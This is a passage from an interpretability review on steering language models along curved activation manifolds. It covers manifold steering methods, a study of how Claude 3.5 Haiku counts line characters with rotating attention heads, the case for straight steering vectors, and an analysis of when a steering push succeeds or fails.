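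Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, reused the weekday, month, letter and age tasks with the same model and layer. They object that manifold steering needs labelled averages and a choice between a closed and an open curve, and that both strongly affect the result. They instead train a small network to map activations to a space in which distances match differences in output, then find short paths in that space. Their method still needs a list of the relevant words, but it doesn't need labels for individual prompts or a prescribed order.

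By the energy measure, this method did better than its rivals by a factor of 12 for weekdays and 2.4 for months, but worse for letters and ages. So a spline through the averages doesn't always give the most natural outputs. Oozeer and colleagues claim only that a low-dimensional approximation is useful for steering. They don't claim that a true smooth manifold exists, since the data are finite and clustered. A commentator with a rival theory, deepmanifold, in *Single Token Geometry 04*, calls the original paper important but finds its use of "manifold" under-defined.

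### A curve that counts characters

In all these language tasks, the answer is a position on the curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) instead studied a quantity that the model needs but never outputs. Some texts break every line before a fixed width, such as 50 characters. To predict a line break, a model must determine how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word fits. Its input tokens don't come with character counts.

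The researchers worked with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and re-wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. A linear probe could read the current character count with an R² of 0.985. A relative of the sparse autoencoder had found ten dictionary directions, each active over its own range of counts, such as 35 to 55. Usually two were active at once, which suggested that the directions covered a curve piece by piece. The team then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve rather than a line, despite the linear probe's accuracy, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance.

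A curve has two advantages over a line here. On a line, 150 positions need either a very large range of vector lengths or very small gaps between neighbours. A line also makes it hard to compare two counts, because attention compares a query with a key only through their inner product. If the current count and the line width were single numbers, their product would be 2,100 for 42 characters in a 50-character line and 13,500 for 90 characters in a 150-character line. The product is larger in the second case, although that line has 60 characters left and the first has only 8.

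An attention head can compare the current character count i with the line width k if both are represented on a circle. Suppose each character corresponds to 2 degrees and the head rotates i forwards by 16 degrees. The rotated count's inner product with k is then cos(2(i + 8 − k)°), which is highest when exactly 8 characters remain, whatever the line width.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work in this way. In the residual stream, the probe directions for counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. One head's query and key matrices transformed these directions so that counts lined up almost perfectly with slightly larger widths. Another head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. One head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can together.

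The model counts using a curve, then uses a flat boundary to decide whether the next word fits. A flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't because, near the end of the model, the space remaining and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions. On real text, the boundary ranked a place with a line break above a place without one 91% of the time.

Three kinds of intervention support this account:

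- **Removal.** The researchers set the character-count dimensions to zero in one early layer. The model's loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. They compared this with removing random dimensions.
- **Replacement.** One prompt had reached 42 characters in a 50-character line, and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. The researchers subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve, in three early layers and at the last two tokens, was enough to change the prediction of a line break.
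- **A misleading input.** Some of the counting heads also respond to the symbols "@@", which mark positions in records of code changes. Inserting these symbols into the prompt drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction.

The misleading input is valuable because it doesn't require editing the activations directly. The researchers used what they knew about the heads to predict that an ordinary, if odd, text would cause an error. They also tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction, while a few, mostly from code, strongly disrupted that prediction. Strings that diverted more of the heads' attention also tended to affect the prediction more.

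None of these interventions tests the curve's exact shape. Removing six dimensions would destroy any arrangement within them, and replacing an activation moves it between averages without testing the points in between. The evidence for the shape comes from how the attention heads rotate it. The study also covers only one model and one task, and leaves open how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines.

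### The case for straight directions

Building a steering arrow takes only two sets of examples and a subtraction, with no need to order the examples or choose a curve. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* acknowledges that straight steering works when the concept lies on a straight line. *WAQS* (2026), which proposes a curved method, describes such arrows as strong baselines that take little compute.

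A short straight move can be accurate even on a curve. If the months are evenly spaced around a unit circle, the midpoint of the straight line from January to February is only 0.03 inside the circle, compared with 0.5 for January to May. *Curveball Steering* (2026) varied the curvature directly, using artificial data on spheres. The advantage of curved steering grew with the curvature and with the strength of the push.

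How much real concepts curve therefore has to be measured, and the curvature may often be slight. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) fitted curves to attributes in image generators. Over the full range, a straight line failed to explain 25% of the curve's variation for curly hair and 14% for facial expression. The curved model still predicted the direction of change better, with an average cosine of 0.55 compared with 0.37 for a straight one.

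Curved steering has worked mainly on concepts whose order everyone knows. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge this and name sycophancy and persuasion as harder cases that they have not tested. Kinds of persuasion have no agreed order, so a researcher wouldn't know which points to join, or whether a smooth transition in the output was the right one.

### A successful push and ordinary use

Suppose a network's output is a + ReLU(b − 10), where b records the brightness of a photograph and never exceeds 5 on real inputs. The second term is then zero for every real photograph, so swapping one real brightness for another doesn't change the output. Setting b to 12, however, raises the output by 2, which could be mistaken for evidence that the network uses brightness on real photographs. Interventions that stay within the range of real activations are therefore more informative, which is a reason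 to follow a fitted curve even if its exact shape is uncertain.

An intervention that keeps activations within their normal range may still not show how the network computed its answer. At layer 28 of 32, the activation at the answer position already largely determines the answer, so replacing it with the average for "Friday" should make the model output "Friday". This shows that later layers can use the replacement, but not how earlier layers did the addition. The line-length study goes further because it traces the quantity from the layers that compute it to the decision that depends on it.

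A failed push is also ambiguous. The activation may not have left one of the flat regions that Janiak and colleagues described, or the context may leave little room for the concept. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, calculate how a small push v changes the total probability of the words linked to a concept. If the push changes the score of token i by zᵢ, that token's probability changes by about pᵢ(zᵢ − z̄), where z̄ is the average change weighted by the probabilities p. Adding this up over the concept's words gives a covariance, which splits into

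σ(z) × σ(r) × correlation(r, z),

where r is 1 for the concept's words and 0 for all others, and every term uses p as weights. The first factor measures how strongly the push affects the scores at all. The correlation measures whether it favours the right words. The middle factor depends only on the context. If the concept's words have a total probability of q, it equals √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is 0.5 but only 0.03 when q is 0.001.

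Across 50 concepts and four language models, the effect of a push fell by 84% when σ(z) was low and by 95% when σ(r) was low. When the correlation was low, an arrow could suppress its own concept. The model's output was sensitive to only a small set of directions, typically equivalent to about 1% of the coordinates, and this set changed with the context. Arrows between averages had 26% more effect on the scores than probe directions. Restricting probes to the sensitive directions improved steering by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and lowered the probes' accuracy at detecting the concept by only 3%. A push along a given direction may therefore work on one set of prompts and fail or backfire on another.
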